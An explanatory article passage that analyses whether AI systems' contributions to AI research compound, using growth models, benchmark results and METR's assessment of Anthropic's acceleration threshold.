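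Meta's 20% energy saving applies only to the fans that supply air, not to all cooling. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) says the company has used AI for airflow since 2021 and reports the pilot results shown in the table. Meta's *Closed loop cooling explained* (2026) says the method is no longer an experiment, but it repeats the pilot figures, so it is unclear how much energy the method saves across the company's data centres.

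## Whether the gains compound

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and one of its kernels cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the system has slightly sped up work on its own successors. Whether many such gains would compound depends on which of three things people mean by the word.

Gains can multiply across parts of a system. If a new optimizer needs 10% fewer training steps and a new kernel makes each step 10% shorter, training takes 81% of the original time (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

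Second, gains can accumulate, because each search starts from the result of the last one. If each round makes a program 1% faster, ten rounds make it 10.5% faster and 70 rounds double its speed. The growth rate stays constant, as with savings at fixed interest.

Third, a gain can make the next one easier to find, as when faster training lets researchers run more experiments. Only this kind of compounding can speed up progress without more people or chips.

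### A model of the loop

Economists study the third kind with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model to a given quality takes half the computation, and let R be research effort. The growth rate of A is

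g = c · R^λ · A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as A rises. If R stays fixed, growth slows whenever β is above zero. Studies of software, like those of farming and computer chips, suggest that it is.

If better algorithms also produce more research, so that R rises in proportion to A, then g is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. The table shows the results for two sizes of gain.

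| Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 3 if λ − β = 0.5 | Gain in round 3 if λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 0.99% |
| 50% | 78% | 34% |

If the first round gains 1%, the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart. Even in the accelerating case, efficiency takes about 59 rounds to double, and by then each round gains only 1.4%. If the first round gains 50%, the difference is obvious by the third round. A series of small gains is therefore weak evidence about whether the loop is accelerating.

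Assuming that R rises in proportion to A is also optimistic, because a faster kernel shortens experiments but doesn't supply more researchers or better ideas. If a 1% rise in A brings only a 0.5% rise in R, growth speeds up only when λ is more than twice β.

### Discovered optimizations and a year of progress

Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of yearly algorithmic progress. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given result in pretraining, the main stage of training on text, falls to a third each year. For the whole training process, Whitfill and colleagues estimated in 2025 that efficiency improves 3.5-fold each year, and Ho estimated in 2026 that it improves tenfold.

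The next table converts three of the AI-made gains from earlier sections into days of ordinary progress, using the lowest and highest of those rates.

| Find | Gain | Days at 3× a year | Days at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's Gemini kernel | 1% less training time | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5's speedrun recipe | 17% fewer steps | 62 | 30 |
| Recursive's autoresearch recipe | 1.3 times as fast | 87 | 42 |

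Only one of the three gains is known to have sped up a large model, and it is by far the smallest. The other two come from tiny models, and the searches that produced them drew on known techniques, so these gains partly repeat progress that the yearly estimates already include. The conversion is also rough for the kernel, because the estimates measure computation rather than time.

AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in training time would matter more if such improvements were frequent. One every three days would compound to roughly a threefold improvement in a year, but Google hasn't reported training gains at anything close to that rate.

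### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives evidence that AI models are getting much better at this kind of search. The company repeats the same test with each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

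The test measures how well a model can optimize a fixed program with a clear score. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speedup. A program that can become 52 times as fast was running at less than 2% of its achievable speed, and code that companies have tuned for years has far less room for improvement. Comparing models is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

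Anthropic also reports on a less tightly defined task, in which agents looked for ways to let a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weakest and best possible results. Claude-based agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

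### Where the loop could weaken

Hardware limits how fast a kernel can run. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel running at 50% efficiency, which can at most double in speed. A score such as SOL-ExecBench's measures how close a kernel is to that limit, but searching for better kernels can't raise it. Optimizers and architectures have no such obvious limit.

By Amdahl's law, repeatedly speeding up one part of a system brings smaller overall gains each time. If AI can improve only some of the processes that training needs, progress may speed up for a while, then stall unless AI begins to improve the others too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Anthropic has encountered a version of this problem because Claude writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

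METR found signs of diminishing returns in the NanoGPT speedrun. People who work on the contest suggested that human labor costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. An agent's first gains cost less than that, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run. A stronger agent may keep improving for longer, since Fable 5 made progress for more than a week in Prime Intellect's trial.

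The need to run experiments may limit compounding the most. An agent can propose an optimizer in minutes, but testing it on a large model takes far longer, and many gains found on small models disappear on larger ones. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If progress needs ever larger experiments, extra AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips.

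Economists don't yet know how far research labor can replace computing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, tried to estimate this from how companies responded to changing prices. Their results were inconclusive, partly because it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. A company could find out by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labor and computing, but this would be expensive.

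Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains grow with scale, which is another reason to think computing power matters. They estimate that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, better algorithms might bring little further benefit.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a possible reply. Researchers may have found mostly improvements that help in large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply of chips were fixed, people or AI systems might look for methods that work well in small runs, and those methods could keep improving. Better AI also earns revenue that pays for more chips, which would ease the limit on computing power, though more slowly than a new algorithm could.

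### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues draw the process as a graph. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort improves algorithms. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of a loop. After adjusting for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

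(λ/β) · (effect of capability on research) · (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

The ratio λ/β can be estimated from past growth. If progress has been steady, extra research must have just offset the growing difficulty of further progress, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by that of R. If both tripled each year, the ratio is 1.

The estimate of the last term uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Judging from past models, making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the score by about 0.065 points. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least 1%, so a full point must increase it by about 15%.

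The middle term is the hardest to measure. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic employees estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% gain in algorithms leads to only about 0.6% more research, so the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

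The conclusion is sensitive to the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. The table shows how the required value changes with that rate if the paper's other numbers stay the same.

| Estimate of yearly progress | λ/β | Extra research needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5× (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) | 1.14 | 13% |
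| 10× (Ho, 2026) | 2.10 | 7% |

Under Ho's tenfold estimate, 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold in the period he studied, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI, for example, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

The 9% figure is uncertain too. It combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the benchmark score of a different model, Opus 4.8. Employees tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and any gain in their own work would produce a smaller gain in research as a whole, which also needs chips. These errors would make the true value lower than 9%. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

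Two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026). They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Measurements at Anthropic

Newer data come from inside Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company crosses it if AI helps it make as much progress in one year as it would otherwise have made in two, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count as doubling progress.

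In July 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. The newsletter thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

On 5 November, METR published an assessment based on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to stop further progress.

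Part of the increase comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the judgment of most METR staff on the project concerns well-specified tasks. Automated search works best on such tasks, and progress on them may not carry over to work without a clear score.

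Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

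On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about where the company's research is heading, not about a single model.

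The timing of the crossing is also uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the company's August report, but most of the researchers involved at both organizations lean toward a later date.

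A doubling of the pace is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but it doesn't establish that the acceleration will sustain itself. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and new tools double research effort once. Growth doubles at first, but ideas become harder to find as A rises, and growth returns to its old rate once A is twice what it would have been without the tools. Growth keeps rising only if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to outweigh that difficulty. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a similar distinction using another growth model. It finds that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that a self-amplifying loop can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

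Staff reports suggest that the feedback may be getting stronger. Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At the threshold set by Cunningham and colleagues, 15% per ECI point, productivity doubles with a gain of four or five points. If the internal model is ahead of Mythos 5 by less than that, the reports, taken literally, would put the loop above the threshold. But they come from informal polls and interviews, and are open to the same doubts as the earlier fourfold estimate.

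It is also unclear how much of the acceleration comes from algorithms that AI discovered. METR found that most of it came from people using AI as a research assistant, which can include writing code and running experiments as well as finding better methods. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced, which would help separate AI's discoveries from its other help with research.
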